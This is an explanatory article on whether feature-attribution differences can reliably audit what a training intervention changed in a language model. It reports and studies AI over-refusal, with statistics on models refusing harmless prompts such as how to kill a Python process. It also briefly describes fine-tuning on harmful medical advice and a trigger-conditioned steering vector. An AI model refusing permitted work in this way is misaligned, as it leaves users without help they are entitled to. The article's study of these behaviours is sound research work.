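# Can feature attribution reliably audit what a training intervention changed?

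## What an auditor compares, and what the comparison is meant to show

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input, such as each word of a question, contributed to it. Some auditors of language models compute these scores before and after further training and treat the difference as a record of what the training did. This approach is reliable only to the extent that changes in the scores reflect changes in the model.

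A chatbot might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a running program. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so that a question about killing a Python process can be compared with one about killing a person. In their tests, a Llama 2 chat model from Meta, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. They blamed "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Some later models do much better. On 340 similar safe prompts, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, found that Llama-3.3 fully or partially refused 5.4% and DeepSeek-R1 3.9%. The problem has not gone away, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) still uses the Python question as a working example.

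Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, largely removed the fault from a small model through training. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 examples, including 200 dangerous requests paired with refusals, and the resulting model refused the Python question as harmful. They then trained other copies with short reasoning before each refusal. One of these copies replied that the question was about programming and explained how to stop the process. On the XSTest safe prompts, the model trained without reasoning answered 74%, compared with 79% for copies trained on reasoning written by the pre-trained model and 92% for copies trained on reasoning written by GPT-4.

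An auditor wants to know whether the retrained model relies less on the word "kill". The model's answers alone don't show this. "Kill" may have less influence than before, "Python" may have gained enough influence to outweigh it, or the model may have become more willing to answer any question. The difference matters because the next user may ask how to kill a process without mentioning Python.

It is reasonable to suspect that single words trigger some refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took benign prompts that models refused and swapped one word for a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while swapping an inert word changed them by at most 2 points. Si and colleagues tested their own models by altering words and observing the output, and concluded that training with reasoning had reduced the reliance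 on words like "kill". But they used only five prompts. The plots in their appendix cover requests such as "How to kill a person?" and "How to make cocaine?", where the alarming word is a good reason to refuse, and include no Python question.

### Models and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding and passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic. Learned numbers called weights determine this arithmetic. At the end, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

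Pre-training sets a network's weights using a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and adjusts the weights to make the example responses more probable. Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a separate model to predict those judgements, then reward the language model for responses that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimization adjusts the weights directly from the judged pairs, without a separate model. All of these are training interventions. The network before the intervention under audit is the base model, and the network after it is the aligned model.

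Attribution methods explain a single number, so the auditor has to turn "the model refuses" into one. A simple choice is the logit of a token that opens a refusal, such as "Sorry".

### The attribution formulas

The input features are $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the output number is $f(x)$, and the score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. Several methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as an embedding of all zeros. For text, the gradient formulas give a score for each coordinate of a token's embedding, and the auditor combines these into one score per token.

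The gradient is the simplest score:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It answers the question: how fast would the output change if this feature moved slightly?

Gradient × input multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

How much would the feature contribute if the model kept the same slope everywhere?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

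$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As all the features move together from absent to present, how much of the change in output comes through this one?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them:

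$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Computing it exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice software estimates the values, often by sampling.

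Occlusion removes one feature and reruns the model:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

An auditor can test a feature's effect by removing that feature alone and seeing how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of photographs with a grey square to find out whether an image classifier was using the object or its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply.

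Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness: their scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The other formulas don't guarantee this. Three toy functions show how much the methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use the first and third, and Sarpong and Commey use the second. For each, the baseline is zero and the output rises from 0 to 1. ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

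| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2 | x₁ · x₂, at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The first function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is zero even though x is responsible for the whole output. In the product, removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so occlusion gives each of them full credit. In the third column, Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller number, which sets the minimum all along the path, while the Shapley value splits the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. None of these results is an error, but switching methods between models can produce a difference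 with no training at all, so an audit has to use the same method for both.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two further methods that apply mainly to image classifiers. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part as a heatmap. Guided backpropagation carries the gradient back from the output to the pixels but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.

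### Three claims

An auditor with scores for both models may claim that the model changed, that a particular feature gained or lost influence, or that this shift explains the change in behaviour. Each claim is stronger than the last, and evidence for a weaker one does not establish a stronger one. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, gathered evidence on all three by fine-tuning small language models on harmful medical advice. Their main results come from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters.

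An auditor doesn't need attribution to show that a model changed. Training nearly always alters the weights, so the claim of interest is that behaviour changed, and testing it requires measuring both models on the same prompts. Ciaperoni and colleagues counted how often replies recommended urgent care on 93 prompts describing emergencies. The rate began at 29%, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 8.6 to 29 percentage points. The low end is slightly below the 10 points they had set as the smallest shift worth explaining. They also trained a placebo model with identical settings but correct medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly. This links the fall to the bad advice rather than to fine-tuning itself. For the chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be refusal rates on many harmless prompts, including those of a placebo model.

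Showing that training changed a word's influence requires attribution scores from the model before and after training. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) traces false refusals to words such as "Exploit" and "Fraud", and *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) reports trigger tokens that recur across model families. Both results describe models as they are, so they don't show whether safety training created the sensitivity or it was already there from pre-training. In an example from Ciaperoni and colleagues, Integrated Gradients on the fine-tuned model alone ranked "headache" as the most important word in a prompt. When they subtracted the original model's scores, "mild" had the largest increase. It ranked first in all three repeats of the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) write this difference in scores as Δφ in *Delta-Audit*.

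Repeats of this kind show that a result is stable. To show that it is specific to the trait under audit, the auditor also needs a control difference, which is the same subtraction for two models that do not differ in that trait. The best check is to test the method on two models whose true difference is already known. Agreement with human expectation is a weaker check. Yuan and colleagues compared three attribution methods against words that annotators had marked as likely to cause refusal, but the annotators marked what they expected to matter, and a model may be reacting to something else.

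Shapley values satisfy a consistency property that Lundberg and Lee state for any two models: if a feature adds at least as much in the new model as in the old, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. So if the exact Shapley value of "kill" falls, the word must add less in at least one combination of surrounding words. The fall does not identify that combination, which may not be the full prompt that users type.

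The auditor has to intervene to say that the shift explains the behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues call their attribution differences "primarily correlational" and also ran a patching experiment, copying the original model's internal activity at one late layer into the fine-tuned model as it wrote. The urgent-care rate recovered by 11.8 points, while patching an early layer brought no significant recovery. This is causal evidence about a layer, but it does not test whether added weight on "mild" produced the bad advice. Testing that would take an experiment on the word itself, such as deleting it for both models and seeing whether the gap between them closes. The chatbot's auditor could run a similar test by replacing "kill" with "stop".

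### Why two models are harder than one

Every score contains some error, from sampling, from the approximation of an integral or from an ill-suited baseline. A comparison takes in the errors of both models. If the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_B$ in the base model and $\sigma_A$ in the aligned model, with correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance of the error in the difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

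Suppose "kill" has an attribution score of 0.40 before training and 0.34 after, each with an independent error of 0.05. Both scores are clearly above zero, but the difference between them is −0.06 with an error of about 0.07, so it isn't evidence that the score changed. Any errors the two models share cancel when the scores are subtracted, and an auditor can hope that many are shared when one model was trained from the other. But training may also change the attribution method's errors, and those changes would not cancel.

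The auditor also has no correct attribution to check against. Wang and colleagues point out that attribution divides one prediction among many unknown scores, so it has infinitely many solutions without further conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between problems with the method, problems with the model, and artefacts of altering the input. When an auditor compares two models, a surprising difference could come from any of these sources for either model.

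The true change may also be small compared with everything that stayed the same. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) compares token scores between models fine-tuned in three ways, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This measure can hide the change an auditor is looking for. If twenty tokens have equal scores and one score is halved, the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is still 0.994.

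Changes inside the network follow a similar pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tracks the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are learned directions in a model's internal activity that people can often read as concepts. Only 7 to 27% of the latents shifted under fine-tuning, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. A change in a latent's activity need not match a change in its influence on the output. The majority of the latents that shifted most also had no apparent connection with alignment and dealt with things like conversation structure or particular tokens, so a large shift is weak evidence that the auditor has found the trait the training was meant to change.

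## How an attribution difference is calculated and what it leaves out

To calculate an attribution difference, an auditor first fixes the input, the output number to explain and the baseline. The auditor then scores each feature in the base model and again in the aligned model, and subtracts the first score from the second:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi_i^{\text{aligned}} - \phi_i^{\text{base}}$$

Suppose the input is the Python question, the output is the logit of "Sorry" and the method is occlusion. In the base model, the logit is 2.0 on the full question and 0.5 when the baseline value replaces "kill", so "kill" scores 1.5. In the aligned model, the two logits are 1.0 and 0.2, so "kill" scores 0.8. Its Δφ is therefore 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7.

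Everything else has to stay the same, including the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, because a language model processes these as tokens too. Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for matched prompts, target outputs and decoding settings (the rules for picking each next token). If these don't match, a difference in scores may come from how the auditor measured the two models.

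The gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion are all linear in the model, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues list among their axioms. This means that the attribution scores for the difference between two functions equal the difference between their scores. So Δφ is also the attribution of a single function, $f_{\text{aligned}} - f_{\text{base}}$, which gives the change in output that training caused at each input. This holds exactly only when both models receive the same numerical inputs. Full fine-tuning can alter the embeddings, so the same word may enter the two models as different numbers.

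### Delta-Audit

Hemmat and Fatemi built Delta-Audit, published in August 2025, around this subtraction. They tested it on five types of classical classifier (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, gradient boosting and k-nearest neighbours), not on language models. For each type, they chose three pairs of settings and trained both versions on three small datasets, for 45 comparisons in total. The datasets were measurements of breast tumours (30 features), chemical analyses of wine (13 features) and tiny images of handwritten digits (64 pixels). Some pairs differ a good deal, such as a random forest before and after a cap on tree depth, while others differ in ways that Hemmat and Fatemi call cosmetic. They trained the two versions in each pair separately, so the "new" version is not derived from the "old" one in the way an aligned model is derived from its base model.

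They scored features by occlusion on up to 256 test examples per dataset, using the training-set mean as the baseline or averaging it with the median. The output was the score of whichever class the new version predicted. They then summarised the differences in several ways:

- Size is the sum of the absolute values of Δφ.
- Rank overlap compares the ten highest-scoring features in each version, dividing the number on both lists by the number on either.
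- Coupling is the correlation, across inputs, between the size of Δφ and the size of the change in output.
- Conservation error is the average gap between the sum of the Δφ scores and the change in output.

| Classifier | Mean size of Δφ | Mean coupling | Mean conservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 0.81 | 29.61 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 0.42 | 17.97 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 0.17 | 5.00 |
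| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

Hemmat and Fatemi conclude that forests shift their reliance on features the most. Part of the difference between forests and the other classifiers probably comes from the units in which their outputs are measured. Forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers produce only probabilities, which Delta-Audit converts to log-odds, using a constant of one billionth to avoid dividing by zero. When all five neighbours have the same label, the score is about 20.7. When one has a different label, it is 1.4. Changing one neighbour's label can therefore move the output by about 19 points, on a scale that the other three classifiers don't use.

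The highest coupling, 0.998, came from a support vector machine on the breast data after a change of kernel, the function it uses to compare examples. Coupling doesn't test direction, because both quantities in the correlation are absolute sizes. If Delta-Audit had reported every gain in influence as a loss, the coupling would have been identical.

Some of the correlation also follows from the arithmetic. Write $\Delta f(x)$ for the new version's output minus the old version's, and $x_{-j}$ for the input with feature $j$ at its baseline value. Under occlusion,

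$$\Delta\phi_j = \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x_{-j})$$

The change in output at $x$ is thus a term in every feature's difference. One of the highest couplings, 0.96, came from two support vector machines on the wine data that differed only in whether the scikit-learn library set the parameter gamma by its "scale" rule or its "auto" rule. On standardised data like this, the two rules give the same number, so the models should differ only by rounding error.

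Hemmat and Fatemi did not know in advance which features had gained or lost influence in any of the 45 pairs, so they had no known change to check the results against. They point to five comparisons in which the conservation error was exactly zero and the top-ten lists matched, and treat these as controls for small changes. But the two versions in each of the five are almost certainly the same model. Three pairs differ only in the algorithm that looks up the nearest neighbours, and one is the gamma pair again, on the breast data. The last is a pair of forests on the wine data that consider either √13 or log₂ 13 features at each split, and both numbers round down to 3. A zero difference between identical models confirms that the subtraction works, but not that Δφ picks out the right feature when something has changed.

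The wine data are also a poor test of rank overlap. Two lists of ten features drawn from the same 13 must share at least seven, so the overlap can't fall below 0.54.

### What the differences add up to

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, so subtracting one model's sum of scores from the other's gives

$$\sum_i \Delta\phi_i = \big[f_{\text{aligned}}(x) - f_{\text{aligned}}(x')\big] - \big[f_{\text{base}}(x) - f_{\text{base}}(x')\big] = \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x')$$

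The attribution differences add up to the output change at the input minus the output change at the baseline. The auditor set out to explain only the output change at the input.

Delta-Audit's conservation error omits the change in the model's output at the baseline, $\Delta f(x')$. It compares the sum of Δφ with $\Delta f(x)$ alone, so even a complete method would show an error equal to the average size of $\Delta f(x')$. Logistic regression's score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and occlusion is complete for such a function, so its entire error of 0.53 must come from the change at the baseline. For the other classifiers, the error combines this change with occlusion's failure to be complete. Hemmat and Fatemi advise switching to a method such as Integrated Gradients when the error is high, but this would remove only the part caused by occlusion. Adding $\Delta f(x')$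 to the sum of Δφ before comparing it with $\Delta f(x)$ would fix the measure.

The identity can also be used to check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that approximating Integrated Gradients with 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, although they needed up to 1,000 for a translation model. That tolerance may be too loose for comparing two models. If the output rises by 10 between the baseline and the input in both models, a 5% error is 0.5 in each, which could hide a training effect of 0.3.

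### A change that no feature's score records

Suppose training adds the same amount $c$ to the refusal score for every input:

$$f_{\text{aligned}}(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + c$$

The output changes by $c$ at both the input and the baseline, so the attribution differences sum to zero. Each difference is also zero, because a constant has no gradient and cancels whenever occlusion or a Shapley value subtracts one output from another. Changing the attribution method therefore won't reveal the change.

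Behaviour can still change a great deal. Suppose the model refuses whenever its refusal score is above zero, and a harmless question scores −0.5. If training adds 1 to every score, the question now scores 0.5 and the model refuses it. The auditor finds Δφ = 0 for every word and could easily report, correctly, that training did not change how the model relies on its input. The report would miss the uniform increase in scores that caused the new refusals.

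On Delta-Audit's measures, such a shift would produce an attribution difference of size zero and a perfect rank overlap, and the coupling would be undefined because the output change never varies. Only the conservation error would indicate a problem, and it would equal the size of the shift. An auditor who blamed this error on occlusion and switched to Integrated Gradients would get the same zero differences and the same error.

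Developers can deliberately produce a shift much like this one. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to emit a special token before it refuses. Developers can then adjust the refusal rate without retraining by changing the probability threshold at which that token triggers a refusal. Lowering the threshold for all prompts has the same effect on decisions as raising every score.

There is also some evidence for general shifts inside models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction in the model's internal activity for each of 11 groups of prompts, ranging from hate speech to requests with missing information. The directions were quite different, but adding any of them raised the model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts together. However, the researchers steered the model rather than training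 it, and two refusal rates can rise together without every score rising by the same amount.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With these matrices confined to one layer, they examined what the matrices contributed on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On most of their tasks, the contributions lay almost entirely along a single direction, and they describe the fine-tuning as essentially adding a constant vector.

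A constant vector in the middle of a network need not produce a constant change in its output, because later layers transform it. In one of their own experiments, for example, they trained a single fixed vector to make the model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it worked on new prompts of the same kind. An exactly uniform shift is therefore best treated as a limiting case. A real intervention may well combine a general shift with changes tied to particular words, and Δφ captures only the word-specific changes.

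Sarpong and Commey write a complete attribution as the feature scores plus an offset, which equals the output at the baseline. An auditor can easily measure the missing part by subtracting the two models' offsets as well as their scores. A uniform shift then appears as a change of $c$ in the offset. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, which lets the reader ignore the offset, but training can move that output away from zero in the aligned model. For text, the usual baseline is a row of all-zero embeddings, which no user could type, and a different baseline can reverse the sign of a Δφ. It is therefore also worth measuring the change in refusal score on a range of ordinary harmless prompts.

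### Raw scores and shares

Even with the offset in hand, an auditor has to decide whether to compare the scores themselves or each feature's share of the total. Consider a toy refusal score with two features. The first, $w$, is 1 if the prompt contains a sensitive word and 0 otherwise. The second, $h$, is 1 if answering would lead to a harmful outcome. The model refuses when the score is above zero:

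$$f_{\text{base}} = w + h - 1.2 \qquad f_{\text{aligned}} = 1.5w + 4.5h - 1.2$$

A question about killing a person has both features. With zero as the baseline, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the same scores, because the function is a weighted sum.

| | Base model | Aligned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive word | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful outcome | 1 | 4.5 | +3.5 |
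| Word's share of the total | 50% | 25% | −25 points |

The word's raw score rose by half while its share fell by half, so it is unclear from these two figures whether the model came to rely on the word more or less.

For an auditor worried about false refusals, the raw score is the right measure. The Python question has the sensitive word but no harmful outcome, so its refusal score is −0.2 in the base model and 0.3 in the aligned model, which means training has made the model refuse it. The fall in the word's share suggests the opposite, because the share depends on how strongly the model reacts to harm, which the Python question lacks.

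The share is more useful when the question is what mostly drives a particular refusal. On the prompt about killing a person, harm now accounts for three quarters of the total, and a developer who wants refusals to rest on harm and not on vocabulary could fairly call that progress. Shares also help when only the scale has changed. If training had tripled everything in the base model's formula, including the −1.2, the model would refuse exactly the same prompts as before. The word's raw score would have tripled and its share would still be 50%. (The model would be more confident, though, and if it picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities, its refusal rate could still change.)

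Neither number replaces the offset. If the aligned model's constant were −2 instead of −1.2, the Python question would score −0.5, further from refusal than in the base model, even though the word's raw score had risen by 0.5.

Shares are hard to interpret when scores have different signs. Scores of 3 and −2 total 1, so their shares are 300% and −200%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this. Delta-Audit does so when it measures how far the distribution of scores has shifted, but it also drops the signs, so a feature that went from strongly favouring a class to opposing it just as strongly would register no change. Cosine similarity keeps the signs but does not reflect overall size. It is 0.89 for the two pairs of scores in the table, and would be exactly 1 if training had tripled both scores.

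*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* includes both kinds of comparison, for models that turn building regulations into computer code. The average cosine similarity was 0.45 between a model fine-tuned with LoRA and one fine-tuned with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision. It was about 0.29 between either of them and a fully fine-tuned model. The heatmaps use one colour scale for all three models on each regulation, so they preserve differences in size, which cosine similarity ignores. For a rule about discharge pipes, the same phrases stand out in all three models, but more weakly in the QLoRA model.

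### Which output to explain

The auditor must still choose which number $f$ should be. If the base model begins its reply to the Python question with "You" and the aligned model begins with "Sorry", the auditor could explain the logit of either word or the difference between the two logits. Suppose "kill" contributes as follows.

| Output | Base model | Aligned model | Δφ of "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
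| Logit of "You" (the base model's answer) | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Logit of "Sorry" (the aligned model's answer) | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| "Sorry" minus "You" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the output is the base model's answer, Δφ explains why support for the old reply rose or fell, and "kill" seems to contribute more to answering than it did before. "Kill" also seems to contribute more to refusing when the output is the aligned model's answer, where Δφ explains the change in support for the new reply. The logit difference measures the choice between the two replies, and "kill" has exactly the same influence on it as before, so the new refusal must come from another word or from a shift in the offset. Explaining each model's own answer would be worse than any of these, because the subtraction would compare the word's contribution to "Sorry" with its contribution to "You".

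Delta-Audit uses the new version's answer. When Hemmat and Fatemi switched to the old version's answer, conservation error rose and coupling fell, which they took as support for their choice. This is weak support because neither measure tests whether the differences are correct, and the two choices address different questions. With only two classes, the log-odds of one are the negative of the log-odds of the other, so switching the answer would reverse the sign of every Δφ on any input where the versions disagree.

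A deeper problem with attributing a single logit is that its gradient can change arbitrarily while the model's predictions stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this quantity can be any function of the input, $g(x)$, which adds the gradient of $g$ to each logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example in which adding the same term to every logit of an image classifier changed the attributions but not the predictions. The term depended on one corner of the network's last pooling layer.

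Adding the same amount to every answer's logit can change Δφ without changing behaviour, the reverse of the uniform shift, which adds the same amount for all inputs and can change behaviour without changing Δφ. This can happen unintentionally, because the usual losses for fine-tuning and preference training depend on the logits only through softmax. A term shared by all the logits therefore does not affect the loss and can drift during training. Subtracting one logit from another removes it.

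Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed the logit difference for a different purpose, which was to explain why a model predicts one word rather than another. In one example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". When gradient × input was applied to "barking" alone, the word just before the answer usually scored highest, and that word mainly settles the grammar. Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlighted "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlighted "stop". They also used 12 types of sentence that test grammar, with rules to identify the word that determines the correct form. The contrastive scores generally matched that word better than the ordinary scores did.

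Later tests on larger models were less encouraging. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six models a series of examples, only one of which settled the rule, and checked whether attribution could identify that example. For the contrast, they chose in advance the answer that the rival rule would give. Erasing parts of the input did best overall, and the size of the gradient often beat Integrated Gradients, but no method worked reliably across tasks and models. The comparison is a little unfair to Integrated Gradients, because they used contrastive outputs only for the other methods.

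The two fixed answers are hard to choose for a refusal audit because training can change the wording of a refusal without changing how often the model refuses. Joad and colleagues found that their steering directions differed mostly in style, with some producing appeals to policy and others requests for clarification. If the aligned model opens its refusals with "I can't" where the base model wrote "Sorry", the gap between "Sorry" and "You" may shrink even though the model refuses just as often. An auditor can reduce this risk by adding up the probabilities of several refusal openings and comparing the total with a similar total for helpful ones. The list has to include the openings each model tends to use and stay the same for both, or the difference will again include a change in what is being measured.

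## Whether attributions depend on the weights that training changed

Training changes a model only by changing its weights, so an attribution method whose scores barely depend on the weights can't show what training did. Suppose an auditor scored each word of the Python question by how rare it is in English. The scores would look sensible, with "Python" and "kill" above "how" and "do", but they would be the same for the base model, the aligned model and a network with random weights. Δφ would therefore be zero for every word, whatever the training.

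Some attribution methods for images produce heatmaps that depend very little on the model they are meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that heatmaps from several popular methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. To test how much the heatmaps depended on the trained model, they replaced the weights of image classifiers and checked whether the heatmaps changed.

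### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the cascading test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a heatmap for a trained classifier, then replaced the weights of its top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers and computed the heatmap again. They continued down through the layers, recomputing the heatmap each time, until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for the Inception v3 classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained, which shows how much a method's scores depend on each layer.

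A separate test checks whether heatmaps depend on what the model learned from its data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. This network memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same heatmaps for it as for a network trained on the true labels, those heatmaps can't reflect what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

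They compared heatmaps using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pixels' scores, and two measures from image processing. They computed the rank correlation with and without the scores' signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and the other image-processing measure correlates histograms of edge directions (HOG).

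Keeping or dropping the signs of attributions can change whether they appear to depend on the trained weights. Suppose three pixels have values of 10, 1 and 0.1. Their gradients are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3 in the trained network and −0.7, 0.4 and −0.6 in the randomised one. Gradient × input then gives 5, −0.8 and 0.03 before randomisation and −7, 0.4 and −0.06 after it. Ranking the pixels by absolute value gives the same order both times, so the rank correlation is 1, but ranking them by signed value reverses the order and gives a correlation of −1.

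Guided backpropagation failed the cascading test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation heatmap. Their heatmaps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomised. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with a value near zero gets a score near zero regardless of the weights.

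For an audit, the signed result is the relevant one, since absolute values would hide a word's switch from favouring refusal to opposing it.

### Objections to the tests

A heatmap can also stay the same for a legitimate reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct heatmap for a trained classifier therefore highlights the digit, and an untrained network may well respond to it too. The heatmaps then match because of the task, not because of a flaw in the attribution method.

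They therefore built tasks on which trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to spot the erasure. Guided backpropagation, which had failed on the ordinary digit task, now gave clearly different heatmaps for the trained network and a random one.

Another of their tasks resembles an audit. They joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by the image that came from a particular group of five classes. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet18 classifier on the pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the two images for the pre-trained network, but only the espresso for the fine-tuned one. So a method that fails the original test can still detect the effect of fine-tuning, at least when it is as large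 as learning to ignore half the picture. However, the evidence is a set of example heatmaps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging heatmaps by eye.

Integrated Gradients does better on some tasks than its reputation suggests. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied randomisation tests to a graph-based model of the Earth system in a case study of Hurricane Laura, and both Integrated Gradients and gradient × input performed fairly well.

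In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. They showed that pure noise gets close to the best possible result on SSIM, because two unrelated noisy heatmaps have almost nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so part of their success on this measure may have little to do with the weights. Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how much the output fell. On this occlusion test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

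They also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers pass on no signal from a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. By their formula, if one group of signals is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group contributes more under random weights only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits of its 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values. A correct heatmap should stay similar in that case.

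Subtracting the attributions works better here than measuring their similarity. With a linear attribution method, any part of the output that the new weights don't affect cancels out of Δφ. Nearly identical heatmaps are therefore not a problem for an audit, as long as the small difference between them is correct.

Binder and colleagues accept the original argument that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, but they would keep the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check on whether the scores change at all.

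In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in two ways. First, they averaged each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image to reduce noise, and randomised the network from the bottom up. Second, they randomised the whole network and measured the rise in the entropy of the scores' histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. The output of every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass if any change counts as a pass. On the entropy measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient.

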